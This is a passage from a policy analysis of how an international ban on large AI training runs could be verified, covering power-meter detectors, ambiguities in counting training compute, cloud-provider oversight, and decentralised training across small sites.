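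It's also unclear whether these overheads would be similar in a large training run. Kimpson and colleagues measured theirs by training a model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens of text. That took about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly 14 million times less than the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the MIRI draft forbids training. Gargiulo and Kulp used four models that each fitted on one chip. Part of the slowdown they measured came from running inference only as cover. An operator with real customers might have been running that inference anyway, in which case the disguise would add less overhead than they measured.

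If the figures are right, disguising the training would slow a determined state but not stop it. If the disguise required 93 per cent more compute, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on a thousand H100s would take about two months instead of one, and if it required 267 per cent more, nearly four. The delay would give the verifier more time to notice. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate the MIRI team cites, 7 to 14 months of better algorithms would offset all the extra compute.

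### Why the results may be too optimistic

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage and that disguise would be uneconomic for the largest models. Their multi-chip results support this, and among the disguises whose costs were measured, all those that hid much training were expensive. But the evidence comes from small experiments and a simulation, and the facility meter in particular has not yet been tested in a real data centre.

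The simulation's model of training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the model of inference themselves and haven't checked it against real power readings. They also assumed that the power supplies and wiring between the chips and the meter don't alter the rhythm. A test on one chip can't confirm the simulation. On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, the rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4 per cent, because one chip has no others to exchange results with.

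Facilities may also contain equipment that hides the rhythm for innocent reasons. Large swings in power cause problems for the electricity grid, so an operator might install batteries to smooth them out, which would also flatten the signal the verifier needs. The verifier could not tell from the batteries alone whether the operator meant to protect the grid or hide the signal. It could ask to put a meter between the batteries and the chips, and a refusal would be easier to interpret than the presence of batteries.

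Even a strong rhythm doesn't prove that anyone is training a model, since other loads with a regular cycle can also set off the detector. In a data centre that complies with the agreement, a group of servers that only reads prompts might produce a steady cycle under heavy demand, and so might an overnight batch job that runs a model through thousands of test questions. The A100's power controller produced a rhythm too, although in a large facility the controllers would be out of step and their rhythms would partly cancel out.

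Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each facility's known innocent rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. But the verifier would need access to the facility to compile the list, and an operator who knew its contents could exploit it.

### Legal and illegal runs can look alike

The MIRI draft allows smaller training runs, so in many facilities the verifier would have to find out how much training took place, and the rhythm of the chips' activity doesn't show that.

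Baker and colleagues list predicting the power use of a given workload as an unsolved problem, so total energy use can't yet reliably show whether chips are training or running inference. Part of the difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues measured a range of about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an A100 chip, depending mostly on how precisely the chip stores its numbers.

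This range leaves room for hidden work. Suppose the operator declares D operations, and each could honestly have used anywhere from e₁ to e₂ joules. If a hidden operation uses at least h joules, and the energy for cooling and other overheads is uncertain by B joules, a power meter can't exclude

[(e₂ − e₁) × D + B] / h

hidden operations, as long as the chip has enough spare time to do them. Even after assuming that the verifier knew the number format of the declared work, Kimpson and colleagues found that the worst case was 1.16 times the chip's full capacity at that format. It can exceed the full capacity because some formats are faster than others.

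The worst case assumes that everything favours the cheater at once, which may not be possible. A schedule that was actually constructed could hide at least 41% of capacity. With the strictest extra checks, which include re-running the declared work under the same conditions, the worst case fell to 5.9%.

That is a great improvement, but 5.9 per cent of a large facility's computation is still a lot. A hundred thousand H100s can perform up to 10²⁰ operations a second. If the A100 result also held for H100s, the unexplained computation could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. Power readings might therefore confirm that a facility's declaration was roughly right without ruling out a forbidden run.

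### Looking for departures from permitted work

A verifier could record the permitted work and flag anything different, without teaching a detector what training looks like. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using one H200 and 23.4 hours of recordings, including inference that generated answers. The detector learned only from inference and idle time, but it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. It also caught all 188 short episodes of training that Kimpson hid among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

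The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if each chip in a 10,000-chip facility produced false alarms at that rate, the verifier would get about 27,000 a day. The verifier would need some way to combine them before sending anyone to investigate.

The detector responds to any unfamiliar activity, so an alarm may only mean that an honest operator has introduced a new service. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference recordings, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. The alarms made that mistake obvious. But if training gets into the recordings, the detector can learn to accept it and miss hidden training, without any alarms on declared work to reveal the mistake.

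The verifier can check the detector by running some training of its own and seeing whether the detector flags it. In one test, a properly prepared detector flagged all of this training and a badly prepared one flagged 0.17 per cent. The check doesn't expose every problem, because some corrupted detectors still flagged ordinary training but missed a disguised run. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an operator who adapts the disguise to it.

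### What a field trial would have to show

A convincing trial would start with real training on a large cluster, with instruments recording simultaneously on the chips and at the building's power supply. This would show how much of the rhythm measured at the chips is still detectable at the meter. Kimpson and colleagues plan such a study but don't yet have the hardware for it.

The trial would also need a great deal of innocent data. Suppose a verifier wants to be 95 per cent sure that a detector raises false alarms on fewer than one innocent facility-day in 1,000. If it sees no false alarms at all, it needs n days such that

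0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995.

That is 100 facilities watched for a month. Watching one facility for eight years would give as many days but much less information, because the same customers and equipment would keep producing the same patterns. The sample should include busy services with many users, which Rahman and Tajdari identify as a gap in their own data, and facilities with prompt-reading servers, overnight batch jobs and batteries.

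People outside the detector's design team should create the disguises, and the analysts shouldn't know which facilities are cheating. The trial should measure how many disguised runs the detector caught over weeks, how many innocent facilities it flagged, and how much overhead the disguises added at a scale closer to 10²⁴ FLOP. Some facilities should also run legal training, to test whether the verifier can distinguish a small, permitted run from a forbidden one.

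For an agreement between the United States and China, the trial would have to include chips from several makers. All the chip measurements in these studies come from Nvidia hardware, but China also uses Huawei chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. If a detector worked well in American data centres but had not been tested on Chinese chips, the two governments would have another reason to disagree about an alarm.

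The trial would need repeating as the technology changed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as developers adapt models more after their initial training and use more computation to produce each answer.

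## Work that is neither clearly training nor clearly use

Even a verifier that could see every operation on every chip would have to decide which operations counted as training. The MIRI draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", meaning its weights. The backward pass and the weight update clearly qualify. But developers also do a lot of computing that supports or replaces those steps without changing any weights, and two governments could calculate different training totals from identical records.

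The European Union already has to count training compute, because its AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), companies should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's abilities. The guidelines aren't legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and they help decide which companies must assess and document their models, not which training is forbidden. But they cover several cases that the MIRI draft leaves open.

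### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. It writes several answers to a problem, and a program or another model scores them. The computer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model starts on the next batch of problems. Developers use this method to teach models to reason through long problems.

Most of the time in reinforcement learning usually goes into generating the model's attempts, which is inference. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that generation took 65 to 72 per cent of each step. *History Rhymes* (2025) reported 91 per cent for a maths model, 84 per cent for a coding model, and more than 95 per cent when answers could be 32,000 tokens or longer. The share is lower when answers are short. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation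 for the larger of two models took 23 per cent of the time in a brief first stage and 87 per cent in a later stage with longer reasoning.

Writing makes up a much smaller share of the total when measured in operations instead of time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of two operations per weight for each token the model writes, plus two for a fixed reference copy of the model and six for the update. Writing is then a fifth of the total, or a quarter if there is no reference copy. It takes a larger share of the time because a chip that writes one token at a time leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. Chips that finish early also sit idle until the others are done. In *History Rhymes*, the first chip to finish its answers was idle for about 76 per cent of the writing phase.

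The choice of what to count can decide whether a run is legal. Take a model with 70 billion weights that writes 200 billion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them:

- updates alone: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹¹) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP
- updates, writing and reference copy: 10 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹¹) = 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The MIRI draft forbids post-training runs (training after a model's initial large run) that use more than 10²³ FLOP. The first count is under that limit and the second is over it.

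The accused state would argue that generating the attempts is inference, which the agreement permits, and that only the updates change the weights. The accuser would reply that nobody would generate 200 billion tokens of attempts except to train on them. The accuser has the better case, since the MIRI draft lists reinforcement learning as a form of training and the European Commission's general rule would include the attempts. But for models below its top tier, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and lawyers could argue over whether an attempt contributes directly.

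Generating text and updating the weights may also happen on separate machines. For the smaller reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), seven machines generated attempts and two updated the weights. Those two often had to wait for text, so the project used about 14 times as much compute for inference as for training. An inspector who examined only the other seven would find only inference.

Evolution strategies, another way to learn from attempts, cause the opposite problem. The computer makes small random changes to the weights, has each altered copy answer questions, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used this method on a model with three billion weights, without any backward passes. This counts as training under the MIRI definition, which covers any search or learning method that optimises the weights,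 but a sensor that perfectly detected backward passes would not flag it.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is text that a model writes and a developer then uses for training. Imagine that an existing model with 70 billion weights writes five trillion tokens, and its owner keeps the best fifth to train a new model of the same size:

- writing: 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 7 × 10²³ FLOP
- training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP

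The training alone uses less compute than the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors could approve it. If the compute spent generating the training data is included, the total is 1.12 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the draft forbids the project. The draft lists data generation among the methods used to create advanced models, but its definition of a training run doesn't clearly include the compute spent generating data.

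The European Commission would count all five trillion tokens, including the discarded ones. In its example, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Some researchers count compute the same way. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) includes the compute used for every rejected attempt that came before an acceptable one.

But the Commission exempts synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. The exemption makes sense for a company that downloads someone else's dataset and can't know how much compute went into it. In a treaty, though, it would let the owner in the example cut its counted total from 1.12 × 10²⁴ to 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP by posting the text online.

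It may also be unclear, when a model writes a text, whether that text is training data. A popular chatbot with 70 billion weights can use 10²⁴ FLOP in a month by answering its customers. If the company later trains a new model on a selection of those answers, the Commission's rule on discarded data could, read literally, count the whole month's computation toward the new model's training total. The accuser could truthfully say that the answers helped train the model, and the company could truthfully say that it produced them for paying customers. A complete recording of the chips' activity that month wouldn't help to choose between these descriptions.

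### Spending more compute on each answer

A developer can also get better results from a model without changing it. The model can reason at greater length before it answers, or it can make many attempts and submit the best one. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

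which reaches 90 per cent at n = 22. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so it may need more attempts, and someone has to be able to recognise the right answer.

A limit on training does not count work that improves a model's abilities without changing its weights. The MIRI draft's list of methods used to create advanced models excludes methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as prompting. If one state accused another of gaining a forbidden ability this way, the accused state could reply that it had only run an old model for longer, and the agreement's text would support that reply.

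People disagree about how large this gap is. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that extra compute at inference can add new abilities, and that training compute is therefore not a permanent measure of what a state can do. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that extra inference compute doesn't completely break limits on training. These views are compatible because the operator has to pay for the extra compute again with every answer. That is expensive for a service with millions of users, but much less of an obstacle for a state that needs a few answers to very hard questions.

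Counting more of the computation wouldn't necessarily help. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* propose tracing all the computation behind an AI's output, from both training and inference. But 22 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, by a model with 70 billion weights, take about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is about 30 million times less than the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling, so adding it to the model's training compute would barely change the total. To limit this kind of improvement, an agreement would have to restrict what people may ask a model to do, or how long it may work on one problem. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on inference would be more invasive than the controls in their draft.

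### Fine-tuning an existing model

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of text. It changes the weights, so it is training, but parties to an agreement could still dispute whether it produces a new model and which total its compute counts toward.

The European Commission treats later work on a model differently depending on who does it. Anything the original developer does after the first large training run counts as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the Commission's guidelines suggest that a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed that threshold at present.

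A third of the original training compute is a lot for fine-tuning. The legal commentary *European commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning with far less quickly changed what a model could do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* makes the related point that training models to reason probably adds more ability per operation than the initial training does.

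The MIRI draft is stricter and limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues intend this limit for models that predate the agreement. As of mid-2025, 50 to 100 such models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Many have published weights, so nobody can stop people from using them, but an agreement can forbid large changes to them. However, the draft's definition of post-training covers any training run after a model's first, even if the model is new. If a state gave a new model 5 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning, its accuser could cite this definition, and the state could reply that the limit was meant for older models.

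### When permitted runs add up

A series of legal runs can produce a model that would have been illegal to train in one go. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, with approval, and then fine-tunes it five times with 9 × 10²² FLOP each. Every run is below its limit. Together they come to

6 × 10²³ + 5 × (9 × 10²²) = 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is above the ceiling of 10²⁴. Whether this is a violation depends on what the text tells the verifier to count, and on whether each fine-tuning continued from the last or started again from the base.

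| What the text counts | Five fine-tunings in a row | Five separate versions of the base |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | At most 6 × 10²³: legal | At most 6 × 10²³: legal |
| Each finished model, with all the training behind its weights | 1.05 × 10²⁴: forbidden | 6.9 × 10²³: legal |
| The whole lineage, meaning the base and all its descendants | 1.05 × 10²⁴: forbidden | 1.05 × 10²⁴: forbidden |

The MIRI draft limits "any training run", but its definitions and its article on training don't explain how to add runs together, and the draft doesn't define where one run ends and the next begins. Developers routinely save a model's weights, stop, and resume later, so an accuser could describe six runs as one run with five pauses.

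Runs above 10²² FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either side could refuse the fifth fine-tuning. But a developer could get from 6 × 10²³ to just over 10²⁴ FLOP with 45 fine-tunings of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each, none of which would need approval. At the speed assumed earlier for H100s, that would take about two years on a single legal cluster of 16 chips.

Under the European Commission's approach, a developer that did all five fine-tunings itself would still have one model and would have to add the compute from each to that model's total. If five other companies did one each, every modification would use at most 15 per cent of the original compute. That is below the one-third threshold, so none of the companies would take on a developer's duties, even if each had built on the previous one's work. However, a company that combines the weights of several models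 has to include the compute used to train them, so the earlier compute would still count if the five separate versions were merged.

The calculation itself is imprecise. The example exceeds the ceiling by 5 per cent, which is within the 30 per cent margin of error the Commission accepts for estimates. The two texts also treat number formats differently. The Commission counts every operation equally, but the MIRI draft converts operations to their 16-bit equivalent if that gives a higher figure, so one 32-bit operation could count as two.

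### Broad and narrow rules

A narrow rule would count only the operations that update a model's weights, and it would count each run separately. It would be relatively simple to apply and would not restrict chatbots or most university projects. But it would miss the 7 × 10²³ FLOP used to write the text in the synthetic data example, and a developer could avoid it by dividing a large run into small ones.

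Counting whole lineages would stop developers from dividing up training, but it would also catch innocent people. If the base model's weights were public, 4,001 hobbyists who each fine-tuned it with 10²⁰ FLOP would push the lineage over the ceiling, and the last would break the agreement without knowing about the others. DeepSeek-R1 already exceeds the ceiling, so the first hobbyist to fine-tune it would break the agreement. A lineage rule would therefore need to start the count for older models at zero and ignore very small runs.

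Scher and colleagues face the same choice in defining "AI". They admit that their definition may be too broad, but worry that a narrow one would encourage researchers to invent methods just outside it. That is a good reason to lean towards a broad definition in a ban meant to last decades.

Another approach is to restrict the hardware so that less depends on the definition. A draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book on superintelligence, would let inspectors limit the speed of chips and the connections between them, to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. Such limits could slow the exchange of gradients. They would be less useful against synthetic data or the writing phase of reinforcement learning, because chips that can still serve customers can also generate training text. The treaty would also require operators to switch chips off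 if inspectors can't get enough assurance about their use. That rule could shut down ordinary chatbots if it were applied to these cases.

The best compromise seems to be to count by finished model, including all the training behind its weights and any text written specifically to train it. This would catch the five fine-tunings in a row and the private synthetic data without holding hobbyists responsible for one another's training. But the verifier would need to know where a model's starting weights came from, who wrote its training text, and why. Sensors on the chips can't supply that history, so the verifier would depend on records kept by the operator it was checking.

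## Data centres shared by many civilian customers

Records are harder to get when the company that runs the chips isn't the one that uses them. In a cloud data centre, a provider owns or controls the chips, and hundreds of other companies may rent them. The provider knows who rented which machines but usually not what the customers computed, and most customers have never agreed to disclose that to a foreign inspector.

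### What the provider can see

A cloud data centre contains thousands of computers, called nodes, which usually hold several AI chips each. Some customers rent nodes on demand and pay by the second or the hour, so a node can change hands several times a day. Others reserve nodes for days or months. A customer with a large job gets a group of nodes on the same fast network and loads its own software onto them. The provider's systems prevent customers from reading one another's data.

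*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews with cloud providers and their privacy policies to work out what providers know about their customers. Billing records are the most reliable source. They show what hardware a customer rented and for how long, and are hard for the customer to falsify. Names, payment details and internet addresses are easier to fake. Providers also measure power use and the traffic between nodes to keep the equipment healthy, and some collect readings from the chips' own counters. A customer could disguise these readings, but doing so would probably slow its computing somewhat.

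Providers normally inspect a customer's code, data or model weights only with permission, to keep the system working, or when the law compels them.

### Making providers check their customers

Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use providers much as they use banks to fight money laundering. Before renting out enough chips to train an advanced model, the provider would verify the customer's identity and ask what the chips were for. Software would compare the declared purpose with the network, power and chip readings. If they didn't match, the provider would investigate, and could alert the regulator or cut the customer off.

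The United States took a first step towards this in October 2023, when an executive order directed providers to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in early 2024, but the government rescinded the order in January 2025, as Rahman and Tajdari note. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes an international version under discussion, in which developers would announce large training runs to their government or an international body, and providers would check the announcement before releasing the chips.

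Providers' reports would be harder to trust under an agreement between rivals than under domestic regulation. Some AI developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to the company that owns them, and Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. A foreign verifier would also have to consider that the host state could order a provider to lie.

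### Missile silos, fermenters and data centres

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of 24 military technologies, explain why some technologies are easier to limit than others. They focus on two properties:

- Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It is low if the two look alike, use the same production methods and sit in similar places, or if an owner can quickly convert one to the other.
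- Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

Inspectors need closer access to detect cheating when distinguishability is low, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail when both problems are severe, a combination they call the "dead zone".

Long-range missiles, by contrast, became easier to distinguish from civilian rockets. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two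 countries agreed on limits.

Biological facilities are much harder to interpret. Daley points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, which he blames both on these difficulties and on political disputes over issues such as export controls.

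A large AI data centre is easy to find because of the power, cooling and networks it needs, but its purpose is hard to determine. The operator can quickly switch between inference and training, and the same chips may serve shops, hospitals and intelligence agencies. Daley warns that a monitor checking one training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites support national security.

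Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the dead zone. But they were considering limits on military AI, which require a verifier to find out what a system is for. A limit on training compute would apply to both civilian and military models, so the verifier wouldn't need to know a model's purpose.

Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical weapons the same as modern biological weapons: low distinguishability, narrow military use and wide civilian use. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections, even though chemical companies pressed for limits on them to protect trade secrets. Wide civilian use alone therefore doesn't rule out inspections. AI may still be a harder case than chemistry, because Vaynman and Volpe expect armed forces to use it widely too.

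States let inspectors into nuclear plants partly because a plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. An AI agreement could similarly make inspections easier to accept by requiring developers to carry out large permitted training runs in buildings with no other customers. Inspectors there would see fewer unrelated secrets, and any large training run in a shared data centre would be a violation. However, providers could no longer rent the same chips for large training runs one month and inference the next.

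### One suspicious customer among 500

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and 500 customers. One customer rents 4,000 of the chips and has declared that it only does inference. For several nights, the provider's monitoring shows steady activity on these chips, regular surges of traffic between the machines and little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to show this pattern.

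The billing records show that a forbidden run is possible. At the speed assumed earlier for H100s, 4,000 of them could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. The records also narrow the search for other suspects. Reaching the ceiling in 30 days takes about 965 chips, and the site has room for at most 103 customers of that size. The verifier would not need to investigate the other 397, as long as the accounts belong to separate customers.

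The activity could also have an innocent cause. The table lists several such causes, the records that could support each one, and the secrets those records would expose.

| Innocent explanation | Records that could support it | Whose secrets they expose |
|---|---|---|
| The readings came from another customer's work | The provider's log of who had which machines, and when | All 500 customers: how much computing they use and when |
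| Users sent prompts at a heavy, steady rate | Times and lengths of the requests | The service and its users: sales figures and working habits |
| The service processed a large batch of documents overnight | The program, the model and a sample of the documents, for a rerun | The service and its users: the model's weights and the documents |
| A client fine-tuned a model within the legal limit | Training logs, and the weights before and after | The client and the service: training data and weights |
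| The chips ran scientific or graphics software | The software itself | The company or laboratory that wrote it |
| The host state's government hired the service for secret work | The contract and a description of the work | The host state: military or intelligence programmes |

The verifier should probably start with the provider's log, because it already exists and reveals nothing about anyone's code. If the log places the activity on another customer's machines, the service doesn't have to open its files. But on-demand nodes are reassigned between customers so often that a clock error of a few minutes could lead the verifier to attribute the activity to the wrong company.

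The request records look like a good compromise, since they needn't include the text of any prompt. Suppose they show that a model with 70 billion weights processed ten trillion tokens in 30 days. That takes

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about 14 per cent of what 4,000 H100s could do at full speed in that time. A hidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would raise the total to 23 per cent. An honest service might use its chips at either rate, because writing answers leaves them partly idle. To tell the two cases apart, the verifier would need to know how efficiently this service runs its model, and the company may regard that as one of its most valuable secrets.

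The company might refuse to hand over anything. Its contracts may promise users confidentiality, or its government may have forbidden it to discuss the work. A company that was hiding training could give the same reasons. If every guilty company and 80 per cent of honest ones would refuse, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, which makes it very weak evidence of cheating. Treating refusal as a violation would punish many honest companies for keeping their promises to customers.

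The provider would also have to investigate honest customers regularly. If the other 499 customers ran only permitted inference, and each counted as one workload, the 3.06 per cent false-alarm rate in Rahman and Tajdari's baseline test would produce about 15 false alarms in every round of checks.

### When a job is split among providers

A customer could also divide a training job among several accounts or providers, so that no provider sees a run large enough to report. Researchers call this structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank transaction to stay under a reporting threshold.

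Seferis and Fist argued in 2025, according to Rahman and Tajdari, that splitting a job across providers is detectable if each provider can reliably classify the work on its own machines. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, their classifier could do this for ordinary training but not for the disguise that was hardest to detect.

To see what this means for a split job, take one divided equally among five providers whose classifiers make independent errors. At the baseline detection rate of 98.9 per cent, the chance that all five providers flag their share is 0.989⁵, or about 95 per cent. With the hardest disguise, which cuts detection to 42.6 per cent, the chance that at least one of them flags its share is still

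1 − (1 − 0.426)⁵ ≈ 94%,

but the chance that all five do is only 1.4 per cent. A single flag might start an investigation, but it would account for only a fifth of the computation, which might be legal on its own. The 94 per cent is also optimistic. If all five providers used the same classifier, their errors wouldn't be independent, and the chance of any flag could fall towards 43 per cent.

Even with perfect classification, someone would have to add up the compute at each provider and show that the pieces belonged to one run. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers standardise their reports and share information while protecting privacy. They also want providers to record both a customer's total compute and how fast the customer uses it, because a customer who leaves before reaching the threshold will still have rented enough chips for a very large run.

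Linking the pieces raises new doubts, because two accounts with the same owner may have nothing else in common. Honest companies use several providers to get better prices or to stay online if one fails. A cheat might rent under different names. Competing providers may be unwilling to share customer lists, and privacy law may stop them if the customers or data centres are abroad. Seferis and Fist's condition is necessary, but the verifier also needs reliable identities and shared records, which a better classifier can't provide.

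### Checking the work without reading it

Cloud customers pay for confidentiality, and many would object to any scheme that let a provider or a foreign inspector look at their work. They also have reason to worry about governments. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and companies to help with national intelligence work when told to. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A company might reasonably fear that a verification system would give governments another way to get its data.

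Supporters of verification reply that a verifier can check a claim without seeing the data behind it. In confidential computing, a chip runs software in a sealed area that the provider can't read and issues a signed statement of which program ran there. The customer and the verifier would agree on a program that examines the customer's private records inside the sealed area and releases only the result, such as whether any training run exceeded the limit. Some recent chips, including the H100, already have the necessary hardware.

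Such a check could confirm that the suspicious service's chips had spent the month answering requests, but only if it covered all 4,000 of them. If it covered only 3,000, the other 1,000 could complete a forbidden run in about a month.

The technology for these checks isn't ready. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated them in working data centres, and that checks on training were less developed than checks on finished models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that confidential computing would withstand every method available to a state. It suggests adding tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors to existing hardware, but these can't show what the chips are calculating. The most optimistic experts estimate that hardware for states to check each other would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it's impossible.

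A check that releases very little information can reveal more when repeated. Daley warns that a series of reports on total chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival with better AI might later learn more from the stored reports. He wants the inspected side to be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that this would work for large AI data centres against a hostile state.

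The Board also proposes neutral data centres that rival states build and guard together. They could suit a few sensitive jobs, such as testing a new model, but 500 unrelated businesses would have little reason to move there. If those businesses stayed in ordinary data centres and used confidential computing to protect their data, the provider would see even less of their work than it does now. A verifier couldn't treat the use of confidential computing as a sign of cheating, because honest customers would use it too.

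## Training spread across many small sites

Inspectors can find a shared data centre, but they might have no such building to look for if a developer could train a large model on chips in dozens of ordinary rooms, connected only by the internet. Each room could be small enough to be legal, so to prove a breach the verifier would have to show that the chips in different rooms were training the same model.

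### Why chips normally sit together

The gradients that chips combine after every training step contain one number for every weight. Links inside a data centre carry 400 gigabits a second or more, while a home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what the slower link would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Sending and receiving one set of gradients as 32-bit numbers would take

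2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 / (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about eight days. The model needed some 235,000 updates, so training it this way would take 5,000 years.

A method from 2023 called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication" training, lets each site work alone for long stretches. Every site starts with the same weights, θ. Site m trains its copy for a number of steps on its own share of the text and ends up with slightly different weights, θₘ. The M sites then exchange only the differences, average them and update the shared copy. In its simplest form, the update is

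Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ), new θ = θ − αΔ.

If α is 1, the new shared copy is the average of the sites' copies. Epoch AI reports that sites using DiLoCo could train separately for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance.

Later versions also reduce the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo sends the weights a piece at a time while the chips continue training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a version in which a central program merges updates from whichever sites have sent them, and a site that breaks down can rejoin later. In a simulated comparison across eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, while conventional training needed 198 (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*).

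### The largest runs so far

The largest completed run of this kind with published details is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained over ordinary internet links. Anyone with suitable chips could join, and at least 70 participants did, though at most 20 contributed at a time. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers, in compressed form. This cut the data about 4,400-fold compared with sending full gradients at every step.

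A larger model, Orion-100B, is only a demonstration. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, a report from the company that built it, says the run stopped after about two days because of the cost. The run used a different approach, in which each chip holds only a slice of the model. The company Pluralis has used the most machines, training a model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips.

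| Run | Weights | Where the chips were | Training text | Reported loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of eight H100s | 1 trillion tokens | About 18% of the time spent exchanging updates |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups of at least eight B200s | 1.1 trillion tokens | About 5.5% of the time |
| Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Four US regions | Not stated | Little on benchmarks: 64.1% against 64.4% in tests of related models |
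| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 48 single chips in five US data centres | 1.1 billion tokens | About 35% slower while training, plus 18% of the time on exchanges |

Besides losing time to communication, copies that train separately learn less from the same amount of computation. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was like losing a third of the compute. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute to match a single data centre. However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) cites evidence that these methods work better as models grow. Covenant-72B, trained on about half as much text as Meta's older Llama-2-70B, scored slightly higher on some tests and lower on others, but Lidin and colleagues note that the two models' data and training methods also differed.

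According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs over the internet at the end of 2025 used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest runs in data centres. The internet runs were growing faster, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. This gap is reassuring for a rule aimed at the most advanced models, but less so for the MIRI draft, because its ceiling is fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half that ceiling. INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the draft's approval threshold, and each of its groups of chips was half the size of the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored.

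### The gap in MIRI's definition

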